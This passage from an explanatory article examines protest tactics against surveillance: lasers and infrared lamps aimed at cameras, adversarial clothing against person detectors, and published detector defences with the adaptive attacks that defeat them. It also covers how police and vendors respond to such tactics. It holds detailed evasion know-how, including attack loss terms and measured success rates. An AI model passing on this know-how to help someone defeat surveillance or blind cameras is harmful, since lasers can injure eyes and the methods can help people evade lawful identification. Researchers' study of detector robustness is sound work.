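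That evening, hundreds of people with laser pointers gathered outside the Hong Kong Space Museum to protest against the arrest, according to Asia Times (2019). Posters had advertised the gathering as a stargazing rally. People used the lasers as a form of protest, and footage of the evening is not evidence that anyone was hiding from a camera.

Journalists soon described lasers as a way to defeat face recognition. Đuđić Kalinin, in *Hong Kong protesters are using laser pointers to confuse facial recognition*, wrote that protesters were "beating facial recognition" with them. None of these accounts reports a test or names anyone who avoided identification by using a laser. It is also unclear how much face recognition was in use. Fortune noted that it was much less common in Hong Kong than in mainland China, and that the police had refused requests for information about their use of it.

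Police had arrested more than 2,000 people by October, according to Privacy International, but this total doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't separate people found through face recognition from those found through ordinary footage, informants or street arrests. Supporting the claim would require at least the camera's recordings with and without the beam, and the recognition scores for the same people in both.

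A painted or smashed camera can't record anyone's face until somebody cleans or replaces it. But it may already have transmitted images of the faces of people approaching it, and other cameras nearby still work.

### What a strong light does to a camera

Each pixel on a camera's sensor converts incoming light into electric charge and can hold only a limited amount. Once a pixel is full, or saturated, more light doesn't change the recorded value. In a common image format, brightness runs from 0 to 255. Suppose a man's eyes have a brightness of 90 and his cheeks 140, and a beam adds 180 to both. The true values would be 270 and 320, but the camera records 255 for each. The file no longer contains the difference between eyes and cheeks, so neither a recognition model nor a human viewer can recover it.

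If the same light adds only 60, the values become 150 and 200. The difference between them is unchanged, so software can correct the brightness. To hide a face, a beam therefore has to saturate the part of the image where the face appears. Light scattered inside the lens can spread the glare well beyond the bright spot, and automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture in response, but parts of the image may remain usable.

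Glare ends when the laser light leaves the lens, but the beam can also cause lasting damage. The lens concentrates it on a small spot, which can destroy pixels or the electronics next to them and leave dots or lines in every later picture. The evidence for such damage in Hong Kong comes from a few photographers. In PetaPixel's *Hong Kong Protester Lasers Are Frying Photographers’ Cameras* (2019), the war correspondent Michael Yon said his phone seemed slightly damaged after a direct hit, but he was unsure. Another man published a video that he said showed laser damage to the sensor of his professional Sony camera.

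A damaged sensor can ruin a photographer's work without preventing face recognition, because a few dead pixels or a thin line leave most of the image intact and people walking past move in and out of the damaged area. Yon thought most of the damage to journalists' cameras was unintentional, although a few protesters had targeted his when they believed he was filming something sensitive. Such damage can therefore remove independent footage of a protest while the police still have theirs.

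A beam that completely blinds a camera works only while the light enters its lens, and it does not affect a second camera across the street, an officer's body camera or bystanders' phones. A camera recording at 25 frames per second captures 500 frames of a person who is in view for 20 seconds. If the beam misses the lens for 5% of that time, about 25 of those frames are clear. The system in the Ben-Gurion makeup study needed seven recognised frames to raise an alert, and a later search of still images may need only one good picture. A visible beam also reveals the position of the person holding it, and Yon reported that police were arresting people for using lasers.

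Lasers pose a greater risk to eyes than to cameras. The eye's lens, like a camera's, focuses a beam on a small spot, here on the retina, which cannot be replaced and where an injury can leave a permanent blind area. Đuđić Kalinin reported that lasers had injured people's eyes in Hong Kong. Cameras at protests are often handheld or worn on an officer's chest, so a beam aimed at a lens can easily hit a face, and one that misses can reach people behind the camera.

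### Infrared lamps and reflective glasses

Infrared light lies just beyond the red end of what people can see. Camera sensors respond to the part nearest to visible light, known as near-infrared. This would distort the colours in a picture, so ordinary colour cameras have a filter that blocks it. Many surveillance cameras move this filter aside after dark and light the scene with their own infrared lamps. Phones with Face ID also use infrared. Thermal cameras detect heat radiation at much longer wavelengths, so a near-infrared lamp doesn't dazzle them in the same way.

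An infrared lamp on a hat or hood saturates the camera's sensor, as a laser does. It spreads its light widely, so it can reach several night-vision cameras at once, but each receives much less light than it would from a focused beam. In daylight, the filter in an ordinary colour camera blocks most of the infrared light, so the face appears as usual. The same can happen at night under bright street lights if the camera stays in colour mode.

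Such clothing is on sale. *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases*, a blog post from August 2026, mentions a coat with infrared lamps in the hood that are meant to dazzle night-vision cameras. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) also covers clothing with infrared lights and cites experts who caution that the effect of anti-surveillance clothing varies with the system and the conditions. Neither article gives test results for the lamps. Even if the lamps hide the face, their glow makes the wearer conspicuous on a night-vision monitor, and the coat and legs remain visible to a person detector.

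Reflective glasses work by reflecting the light that a camera emits. In 2025, the American eyewear retailer Zenni introduced lenses with a coating that reflects near-infrared light. The announcement, published in Help Net Security's *Zenni ID Guard disrupts unwanted infrared facial tracking* (2025), calls the product "a shield for your face" and mentions security cameras as well as biometric scans. The coating lets visible light through so the wearer can see, which also allows visible-light cameras to record the wearer's eyes.

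The news site 404 Media tested the glasses and confirmed part of the claim. *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that the glasses prevented Face ID from unlocking an iPhone and made the wearer's eyes appear black in infrared photographs. The article adds that an ordinary daylight photograph would still have a good chance of producing a match in a face database. The August blog post states this more firmly, saying the wearer is "still perfectly identifiable" in such a photograph.

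Neither of the two positive results shows that an infrared surveillance camera would fail to identify the wearer. Face ID is a poor substitute for a surveillance system, which could still compare the nose, mouth and outline of the face, since the glasses leave them uncovered. A proper test would run infrared footage of the same people, in coated and uncoated glasses, through a recognition system and count the matches. Wearing a mask with the glasses would leave much less of the face visible to such a camera at night, but daylight would again reveal the area around the eyes, which mask-tolerant software uses.

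The survey by Wang and colleagues also covers attacks that use infrared and visible light to form an adversarial pattern on the face. Such a pattern doesn't need to saturate the camera's sensor, but its effect depends on the model, and like a sticker it may not work on an unknown one.

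## Defences built into detectors, and attacks on those defences

A printed pattern, unlike a mask or a beam of light, works only if the detector responds to it in a certain way. The detector's developers can change that response by cleaning the image before detection, limiting what happens inside the network, or training the network on attacked images. An attacker who has the altered detector can then compute a new pattern against it.

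### Masking, clipping and framing

Many defences are filters that look for the pattern and remove it:

1. Measure, in each part of the image, some property that tends to be unusual in computed patterns.
2. Mark the parts where the measurement exceeds a limit, and fill gaps in the marked area.
3. Blacken, blur or repaint the marked area, and pass the picture to the detector.

Filters differ mainly in what they measure. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) uses the differences between neighbouring pixels. Jedi uses entropy, which is high where many brightness values are about equally common:

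*H* = −Σ *p*_k · log₂ *p*_k

Here *p*_k is the share of pixels with brightness *k*. A window of cloth with two equally common brightness values has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 16 has an entropy of 4 bits. Other filters use a trained network instead of a formula. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks individual patch pixels, and NAPGuard draws boxes around patches, much as a person detector does around people. NutNet uses a network trained to redraw only ordinary images, so any area it redraws badly is suspect.

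A defence that removes a small square from somebody's chest leaves the rest of the person for the detector to find, but removing a pattern that covers a shirt and trousers takes away most of the person too. The Tsinghua University study *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* hints at this problem. On digital figures in clothes with a random, unoptimised texture, Faster R-CNN had an average precision (AP) of 88.52% on its own and 48.46% with the SAC defence in front of it, probably because SAC masked the harmless clothes.

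Clipping takes place inside the network, where a detector represents each location in the image by a list of numbers called a feature vector. Adversarial patches tend to produce vectors with unusually large magnitudes, so Feature Norm Clip (FNC) caps the magnitude. With a cap of 2, the vector (3, 4), which has a magnitude of 5, could shrink to (1.2, 1.6). This keeps the vector's direction but prevents it from outweighing the rest of the picture. Adversarial Patch-feature Energy (APE) first locates suspicious areas and clips features only there.

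A third approach, the Universal Defensive Frame (UDF), adds a computed border to every image. Its developers optimised the border together with an attacking patch, training the border to counteract the patch. The border can also impair ordinary detection. In tests reported in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it reduced AP on unattacked pedestrian photographs from 96.2% to 69.1%.

### Adversarial training

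Adversarial training changes the detector's parameters instead of adding a part to it. The developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximise over allowed δ: *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

where *x* is a training photograph, *y* its correct boxes, δ a change to the image, *f*_θ the detector and *L* its error. The inner part is an attack, which looks for the change that causes the largest error. The outer part adjusts the detector to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two, so the detector keeps meeting attacks computed against its latest version.

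A detector may not resist kinds of changes that were not allowed in its training. Training usually allows the attack to alter every pixel by a tiny amount, such as 4 of 255 brightness levels, which makes the inner search manageable. Nobody could wear such a change, because it covers the whole image and is too faint to see. Clothing instead makes large changes in one area, so experiments are needed to show whether training against faint noise also protects against clothing.

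### Certified defences

The defences above may work, but none is guaranteed to. A certified defence includes a mathematical proof that, for the objects it certifies, no patch within stated limits can succeed, whatever its pattern.

One such method, ObjectSeeker, runs the detector on several versions of the image, each with a different part hidden, and combines the resulting boxes. If one version hides the whole patch, the pattern cannot affect that result, and the detector can still find the person if enough of them is visible. The method therefore needs limits on the size and number of patches. If one patch requires 60 versions of the image, checking every combination for two patches would require up to 3,600.

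Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two certified defences and nine others in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. With one T-SEA patch per scene, an unprotected YOLOv3 had an AP of 32.20%. ObjectSeeker, which is certified, raised this to 69.16%, and NutNet, which is not, raised it to 87.42%. The patch was not designed to evade NutNet, so this result doesn't show that NutNet is safer in the worst case.

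Li and colleagues write that certified methods work only for very small changes and are slow to run. These methods are also hard to apply to clothing, since masking a whole outfit would mask most of its wearer.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Most defences appear effective against patterns that weren't designed to defeat them. Zheng and colleagues assembled 94 patches from 13 attack methods, computed against 11 detectors without defences. The patches reduced the detectors' average AP to 30.74%. NutNet raised it to 76.53%, and the patch-removing filter PAD raised it to 76.12%. However, PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, during which a camera recording 25 frames per second produces 750 frames.

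Filters trained on examples of patches can fail on unfamiliar ones. With SAC, detectors had an AP of 4.17% against a patch called AdvCloak. This rose to 71.29% after SAC was retrained on the benchmark's more varied collection, which did not include AdvCloak. Some filters also lower AP when there is no attack. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives an average AP on clean images of 92.70% without a defence, 89.41% with NutNet and 86.64% with LGS, while SAC caused no loss.

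Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m. Most defences that had worked digitally also worked on these photographs, but PAD did worse than the others because it often misidentified people as patches.

An adaptive attack computes the pattern with the defence already in place. When the filter is itself a network, the attacker can add a second term to the loss:

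*L* = *L*_det + λ · *L*_filter

*L*_det falls when the detector misses the person, and *L*_filter falls when the filter misses the pattern. A filter that either masks a pixel or leaves it alone is harder to attack this way, because a slight change to the pattern usually leaves the mask unchanged and so gives no indication of how to improve the pattern. Attackers can run the real filter but calculate the next change to the pattern as if the filter had left the image untouched. This approximation is called a straight-through estimator.

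Adaptive attacks bypassed many of the defences in the benchmark. SAC was especially easy to bypass, and a smoother pattern evaded LGS. Jedi and a method called Zmask were harder to bypass, because a patch that avoids the properties they rely on is also much less effective against the detector.

PAD also largely withstood attack, but the test was weaker. Zheng and colleagues could not trace gradients through the large segmentation model PAD relies on, so they instead made patches that resembled their surroundings. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had warned in 2018 that obstructing gradients can give a false sense of security, so PAD may have survived only because nobody had yet found the right attack.

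A larger pattern can also help an attacker overcome a defence. The Tsinghua researchers tested FNC with square patches whose edge was a fixed fraction of the diagonal of the person's box. For a person 100 pixels wide and 240 tall, the standard patch would be 52 by 52 pixels and fill 11% of the box. At that size, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53% even against adaptive patches, compared with 37.30% without a defence. When the researchers made the edge 1.5 times as long, filling about 25% of the box, FNC no longer helped against adaptive patches. The defended detector's AP was still above 60% against patches made for the undefended detector, so testing with only those patches would not have revealed the problem.

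### One outfit against nine defences

Printing the pattern on clothing lets it cover a much larger area without anyone having to carry a huge board. The Tsinghua team designed its clothes with the same kind of three-dimensional simulation as AdvCaT, but did not require them to look like camouflage, so the search could choose every pixel freely. The team also shifted the pattern slightly on the simulated garment in each round, to allow for tailoring errors and different body shapes.

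In digital tests, a pattern made for the undefended Faster R-CNN left detectors with seven of the nine defences at an average precision (AP) of 5.32% or less. AP was 7.59% with FNC and 62.65% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained detector had trained only against faint noise of up to 4 brightness levels, so this kind of training carries over to clothing to some extent. But a pattern computed against that detector reduced its AP to 5.97%.

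The researchers then made four outfits, each a shirt and trousers. They computed the first against the undefended Faster R-CNN, the second against the adversarially trained version, the third against the version with FNC, and the fourth against an ensemble of all three. Two people aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall turned in a circle 4 m from the camera. A frame counted as a success if the detector drew no person box with both a confidence and an overlap (IoU) above 0.5. The table gives attack success rates, so lower figures mean a better defence.

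| Defence on the camera's detector | Clothes for undefended detector | Clothes for trained detector | Clothes for FNC | Ensemble clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 13.28% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 56.25% | 69.53% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
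| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 75.00% | 94.53% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 96.88% | 87.50% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |

(IDBD is another filter based on entropy and pixel differences.)

All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of frames out of 128, so the researchers probably took 128 frames of each outfit. If so, the clothes made for the undefended detector hid their wearers from the adversarially trained one in only 7 frames. The clothes made for the trained detector hid their wearers from it in 98 frames, but were less effective against the undefended detector.

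The ensemble clothes avoided most of this trade-off. They succeeded in 64.84% of frames against adversarial training and in 69.53% to 98.44% against the other eight defences. Seven of the nine defences were not used to compute the pattern, so a wearer would not need to know which of them a camera uses. But all the models were versions of Faster R-CNN, and the study did not test the printed clothes on a different detector.

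The count of nine also slightly overstates the result, because the rows for SAC and NAPGuard match the undefended row in every column, presumably because neither filter recognised the cloth as a patch. Jedi was the best of the nine against the ensemble pattern in the digital test, with an AP of 17.24%, but the printed clothes beat it in 87.50% of frames. The researchers suspect its digital result depended on unrealistic rendering.

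The physical results do not include ordinary clothes, so it is unknown what share of the misses would have happened in ordinary clothes too. This matters little for the adversarially trained detector, which found wearers of the first outfit in nearly 95% of frames.

Most defences worked best when the wearer stood sideways to the camera, with less of the pattern showing. When the wearer faced the camera directly, the ensemble clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames against every defence.

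Averaged over all viewing angles, the attack weakened with distance against every defence except Jedi and adversarial training. Adversarially trained detectors are worse at finding small figures, so they are more likely to miss a distant person, with or without a pattern. Against LGS and UDF, the success rate for front and back views dropped sharply with distance, especially beyond 6 m. The average success rate stayed above 20% against each defence at every distance tested.

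In May 2026, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reported a similar result for detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The clothes it tested kept a success rate of at least 70% against each of eight defences, including Jedi, PAD, NAPGuard and a form of adversarial training.

### Training on patches and faint noise together

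The adversarially trained detector in the Tsinghua study had never met anything resembling a patch, let alone a shirt. PBCAT, short for Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training, adds patches to the training. It treats each training photograph as follows:

1. Choose a random place near the middle of an object's box and mark out a square there. Half of the objects, chosen at random, get no patch.
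2. Divide the square into 64 small ones and keep the 32 where a change to the pixels would affect the detector's error most.
3. Change the pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64 brightness levels, and add noise of up to 4 levels to the entire image.
4. Adjust the detector so that it makes smaller errors on the altered photograph.

The change to the image is therefore

δ = δ_patch · *M* + δ_noise

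where *M* equals 1 in the selected squares and 0 elsewhere. A single calculation provides both the next change to the patch and noise and the next adjustment to the detector. Without this saving, the training would take far longer.

Li and colleagues found that training with larger patches made a detector less robust to adversarial clothing. Doubling the patch's edge length reduced AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%, in a version of the method with 16 small squares instead of 64. They suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from. Faint noise covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

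The combination matters a great deal. Training on patches alone left an AP of 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT. Adding the noise raised these to 24.9% and 19.5%, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised them to 63.3% and 56.4%. (The main results give 60.2% for AdvTexture, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

The table shows AP for Faster R-CNN in digital tests. For each row, the researchers computed the attacks with that defence in place.

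| Defence | No attack | Cardboard patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| FNC | 96.8% | 53.0% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

No filter, clipping method or frame in the study kept more than 6.0% against either type of clothing. Jedi kept 64.4% against a patch but only 2.3% against AdvTexture, so a patch test is a poor guide to how well a defence works against clothing. Zheng and colleagues rated Jedi as relatively robust, but they tested only patches and left clothing to future work.

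PBCAT lowered accuracy on ordinary pedestrian photographs by 0.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but they give no figure for MS-COCO, the dataset on which they trained the detector to find 80 kinds of object. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise, according to the paper's appendix.

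The protection varied with the detector. FCOS, which predicts boxes in one step, kept 55.1% against AdvTexture but only 26.0% against AdvCaT. The transformer DN-DETR kept only 16.8% against AdvTexture but 56.8% against AdvCaT. Li and colleagues did not train any YOLO detectors, because the method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a huge image collection, and none was available for YOLO. A vendor that uses YOLO would have to train one first.

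An attack computed on another model had much less effect on the PBCAT detector. T-SEA patches made on an ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's AP to 31.7%, but left the PBCAT version at 90.9%. For the physical test, Li and colleagues used four existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, but the paper gives no rate, and the clothes predate the defence.

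An AP of 60.2% is therefore an upper limit on how well PBCAT resists AdvTexture, because a better search by the attacker could only lower it. No attack aimed at PBCAT appears to have been published since, and nobody seems to have worn clothes computed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues targeted ten ordinary detectors with their AdvTiles camouflage, and PBCAT is not named among the eight defences in the visible-thermal study. The lack of a successful attack may only mean that few people have tried.

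### Separating patterns by scale

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, returned to filtering, but combined it with adversarial training. Their Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) divides the grey version of an image into blocks of two by two pixels. If the top row of a block has the brightness values *a* and *b* and the bottom row *c* and *d*, the filter computes

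*D*_h = ½(*b* + *d* − *a* − *c*)
*D*_v = ½(*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*)
*D*_d = ½(*a* + *d* − *b* − *c*)
*A* = ½(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*)

The three *D* values measure differences in brightness across, down and diagonally within a block, and *A* measures the block's overall brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, a 2×2 checkerboard with 0.1 and 0.9 in the top row and 0.9 and 0.1 in the bottom row has a diagonal difference of −0.8, and its other two differences are zero. In a plain block, all three are zero. The filter combines the three differences into one strength, √(*D*_h² + *D*_v² + *D*_d²), averages it with the strengths of neighbouring blocks and marks the area if the average exceeds 0.17.

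It then repeats the calculation twice, each time on the *A* values from the previous round, which picks up coarser patterns. The limit doubles with each repeat because the *A* values double. Engineers call this a wavelet transform.

The filter blurs the areas it has marked. Blurring could hide a whole person, so the detector runs on four versions of the image, ranging from unfiltered to filtered at all three scales, and the software merges the detection boxes.

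An attacker can evade the filter by making the pattern fainter, so Zhang and colleagues placed the filter in front of a detector trained against faint noise. They argue that a pattern too weak for the filter must change the pixels only slightly, which the training covers. But they prove the converse, that small changes to the pixels produce small *D* values. A large blotch of one colour can change the pixels a great deal and still have *D* values of zero except at its edge. The evidence that the filter and the detector each stop the attacks the other misses must therefore come from the experiments.

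Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks. One computed the pattern using the filter and detector together, another added a penalty for large *D* values, and the third limited the pattern's contrast so that the filter would not mark it. The low-contrast attack worked best against the filter alone, reducing AP with the cardboard patch to 58.78%. With the trained detector behind the filter, none of the attacks reduced AP below 88.00%.

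The filter and training together kept 70.08% against AdvTexture clothing and 54.64% against AdvCaT clothing. The filter alone kept 15.86% and 4.71%. AdvCaT consists of coloured blotches, so its success against the filter fits the gap in the proof.

These results are close to PBCAT's, slightly lower against AdvCaT and about ten percentage points higher against AdvTexture. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their results with PBCAT's, although the two papers share four authors. A rough comparison is reasonable because the ordinary adversarially trained detector scored almost the same in both papers, but the adaptive attacks differed. An obvious next test would be to place the filter in front of a PBCAT detector.

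The filter raised detection time on one graphics processor from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image, which cut the rate from about 44 images per second to 18. That is too slow to check every frame from a camera that records 25 per second. Using only one filtered version takes 23.3 milliseconds but lowers AP against the patch to 78.91%. On MS-COCO, accuracy under a stricter overlap test fell from 37.4% to 34.9%.

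A YOLOv8 detector was harder to protect. Adversarial training of its original network involved a severe trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the main part of the network. Even with this change, the trained detector scored only 66.25% on unattacked pedestrian photographs, compared with 95.96% for Faster R-CNN.

In the physical test, the combination of adversarial training and the filter had an AP of 100% on 192 frames for each type of clothing. Adversarial training without the filter scored 99.01% and 100%. The clothes had been designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN. The test therefore shows that older clothes fail against an adversarially trained detector, but it gives almost no information about what the filter adds.

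### Which side moves last

The order of moves explains why the same defence can look excellent in one experiment and useless in another. Suppose a developer can choose between two detectors and an attacker between two patterns, where pattern A fools only detector 1 and pattern B only detector 2. If the attacker has to print first, the developer picks the detector that resists the print. If the developer has to commit first, the attacker picks the pattern that beats the detector. More generally,

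max over δ of min over θ of *L* ≤ min over θ of max over δ of *L*

The left side is the detector's error when the developer responds to a known pattern, and the right side is its error when the attacker responds to a known detector. The error is at least as large when the attacker moves last as when the developer does.

In the Tsinghua study's test of adversarial training, clothes designed before the detector was trained succeeded in 5.47% of frames, while new clothes designed against the trained detector succeeded in 76.56%. The physical tests of PBCAT and ASD used clothes that existed before the defences. Their digital tests used attacks designed against the defended detectors, and both methods still kept much of their accuracy. But the defences' own developers designed those attacks, and the group's senior author, Xiaolin Hu, also helped create AdvTexture and AdvCaT. An independent team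 might find a stronger attack.

Adapting an attack to a defence requires access to the defended model, which a person facing a commercial camera usually does not have. The design is also fixed once the cloth is printed, while the vendor can still change the detector. If the vendor does, the shirt's earlier success rate no longer applies, and the wearer cannot tell from the street that the detector has changed.

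## How fast police forces and vendors adapt

A pattern that fools a detector works until somebody notices that the system misses people, collects examples, retrains the model, tests the new version and installs it. The documented response times come from two related problems. When medical masks covered half of most faces in 2020, some vendors responded within months. But British police kept using an old face search system for years after its maker had released better versions.

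### Noticing a missed person

Noticing that a tactic works may well be the slowest step in adapting to it, because a detector raises no alert when it misses someone. If 10,000 people pass a camera in a day and its detector normally finds 99% of them, it misses about 100. A person in an adversarial coat raises that to about 101, and the operator sees neither number. Police or the vendor will learn of the failure only if somebody counts the people in the video by hand, sends volunteers past the camera, or arrests a suspect and then finds footage in which the software missed him.

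Even detectable errors in face recognition can persist for years. UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator reviews the results, so a person sees any wrong match. The Home Office upgraded the software in 2021, and its tests the next year found more false matches for women than for men, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The government commissioned an independent test in winter 2023. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of this only in late November 2025, according to the ICO's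 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

Missed matches are harder to find than false ones, so a disguise that works could plausibly go unnoticed for even longer. Masks were an exception because vendors could see that people were wearing them and did not have to wait for their software to fail.

Publishing or selling a pattern has a similar effect. The clothing project noRecognition had raised more than $130,000 on Kickstarter by the end of August 2026, and its founder presented the research at Black Hat, a large security conference, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Even if a seller withholds the pattern files, a vendor can buy a shirt, photograph it and run the pictures through its own detector. The vendor then learns about the pattern and has training examples of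 it. A pattern that someone designs privately and wears rarely may keep working for much longer, but few people benefit from it.

### Weeks to retrain, years to install

Hanwang, a Beijing company whose customers include China's police ministry, started work on recognizing masked faces in January 2020 and began selling the technology about a month later, according to *Even mask-wearers can be ID'd, China facial recognition firm says*, a Reuters story in Malaysiakini. Its rival SenseTime announced a similar system in mid-February, according to TechNode's *Facial recognition firm can ID masked faces in a crowd* (2020).

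Hanwang's team of 20 started with technology from the previous ten years, a database of about six million bare faces and a much smaller one of masked faces. The company claimed a recognition rate of about 95% with a mask and 99.5% without. The masked figure is plausible, since NIST measured a similar error rate for the best older algorithms with its largest masks. Huang Lei, a Hanwang executive, admitted that the system struggled with people who wore sunglasses as well as a mask.

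Anton Maltsev, a Russian developer, gives a similar time for software that tracks shoppers. He says it stopped working when masks appeared, and his friends in the industry retrained it in "a month or two" with some loss of accuracy. His secondhand account appears in *How the Russian state uses cameras against protesters* (2022), a report by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests.

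The Japanese company NEC took longer, even though it was already developing a system for allergy sufferers, who often wear masks in Japan, when the pandemic began. It sped up the work, and the product went on sale in October 2020, according to *Masks no obstacle for new NEC facial recognition system* (Gallagher, 2021). NEC claimed an accuracy of more than 99.9% for people who had registered a photograph in advance and wanted a gate to let them through. That figure doesn't show how well the system would find an unwilling person in a crowd.

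The date a product went on sale also doesn't show when police began using it. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police both used NEC software for live recognition at the time. Computer Weekly's *Major facial-recognition supplier builds system to identify masked faces* reports that neither force answered when asked whether it would adopt technology to get around masks.

Computing time is a small part of the delay. Training a person detector with PBCAT took less than two days, so a vendor with examples of a pattern could have a new model within a week, although it would have to check that the model still worked on people without the pattern.

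Police procurement is much slower. In December 2025, the UK database still used version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec. Cognitec had released that version in 2020 and had since reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. One of the later updates completely replaced the technology for finding faces in an image. If somebody had designed makeup to fool the old face finder, Cognitec's newer product might have found the face anyway, but police would still have been using the vulnerable version. Nobody is known to have tried this. Police in New South Wales, Australia, licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011, never updated it and stopped using it in 2025.

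The UK government says the Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. In December 2025 the Home Office expected an operational trial early in 2026. In an answer from early 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a minister said the trial was still to come "in the coming months". By then police chiefs had known the test results for more than a year, and the new algorithm had already been independently tested.

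A force can change a threshold much faster than it can change a model. After the warning of September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a stricter threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. At 25,000 searches a month, that drop would reduce the number of searches with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500.

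The council was trying to reduce bias, not catch people in disguise, but the episode shows how quickly a national setting can change. Police who suspected that people were evading recognition could loosen the threshold just as quickly, if they accepted more false matches. A reform that protects people from false matches can also help people in disguise avoid recognition.

### Identifying the person another way

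Police don't have to fix the software if they can identify the person another way, most simply by having someone watch the footage. An officer who knows the place and time of an offence can search the recording for a person in an adversarial coat without using a detector. This takes staff time, so it is more practical for investigating a serious offence than for identifying thousands of people in a crowd.

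Moscow police used recordings, software and home visits after a rally for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny on 21 April 2021. They detained few people in Moscow that day but more than a hundred there over the following week. OVD-Info counted 363 later detentions across Russia in connection with that day's protests. Officers woke one student, Artem Pugachev, in his dormitory four days after the rally. In court he saw an ordinary city recording of people walking past, which froze as he turned his face to the camera. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) also describes police visits to the homes of dozens of activists within days.

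OVD-Info heard from 164 people whom police or courts had told about photo or video evidence against them. Police had photographed only 16 of them at a station after an earlier protest. The case files instead contained passport photographs, some from passports that were no longer valid. Never having been photographed by police therefore gives a protester little protection.

At least one person in these files, the activist Dmitry Ivanov, wore a medical mask. A police report of 2 March 2021 placed him at a rally on 23 January, giving a similarity of 77.87% between his masked face and a stored photograph. The case shows that a mask doesn't guarantee anonymity, but a single case can't show how often masks fail. Ivanov ran a protest channel on the messaging service Telegram, so police may already have known whom to look for. The files also don't give a threshold to compare the 77.87% with.

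Cameras at the entrances of apartment blocks and in the metro can show police where a person lives or travels. If a protester hides her face at a rally but uncovers it on the way home, officers may link the two recordings by her coat. Software can make the same link by comparing clothes, build and bag across cameras. A shirt with a bright adversarial pattern is easier to match across recordings than a grey jumper, at least for a human viewer.

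Gait recognition compares how people walk, usually from the changing outline of the body over several steps. It can work when the face is covered or turned away, but loose clothing or a heavy bag can alter the outline. To identify someone by gait, police need an earlier recording of that person walking, and most people have given the state a passport photograph but no such recording. Gait is therefore more useful for linking two recordings of the same person than for naming a stranger.

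Thermal cameras can partly counter printed patterns, because ink that changes a shirt's colour barely changes the heat it gives off. But the clothes in the visible-thermal study from May 2026 fooled detectors that used both kinds of camera. Even when a thermal camera helps a detector find a person it had missed, police would still need a face or some other record to identify them.

Phone and vehicle records don't depend on images of the person. Mobile network records can show that a phone was near a protest, and number plate cameras can show that a car was. The Hong Kong protesters who bought new SIM cards and single-journey tickets were trying to avoid this kind of evidence. Such records place a device or a car at the scene, but police still have to show who was carrying or driving it.

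### Searching old footage with new software

Police can search a recording again after their software improves. In Home Office tests, the 2021 upgrade of the UK database returned seven times as many correct matches as the previous version, according to Wilding and Boffey. A picture that produced no match in 2020 could have produced a name a year later. One developer in NIST's mask tests improved greatly within months.

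At the normal police setting, the upgraded software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the database. The test measured accuracy across demographic groups, not resistance to makeup or stickers. Without such countermeasures, the software is unlikely to miss a suspect whose custody photograph is on file.

A disguise in a recording therefore has to defeat future models as well as the present one. If each new model has an independent chance *q* of recognising the person, the chance of staying unidentified after *n* models is

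(1 − *q*)^*n*

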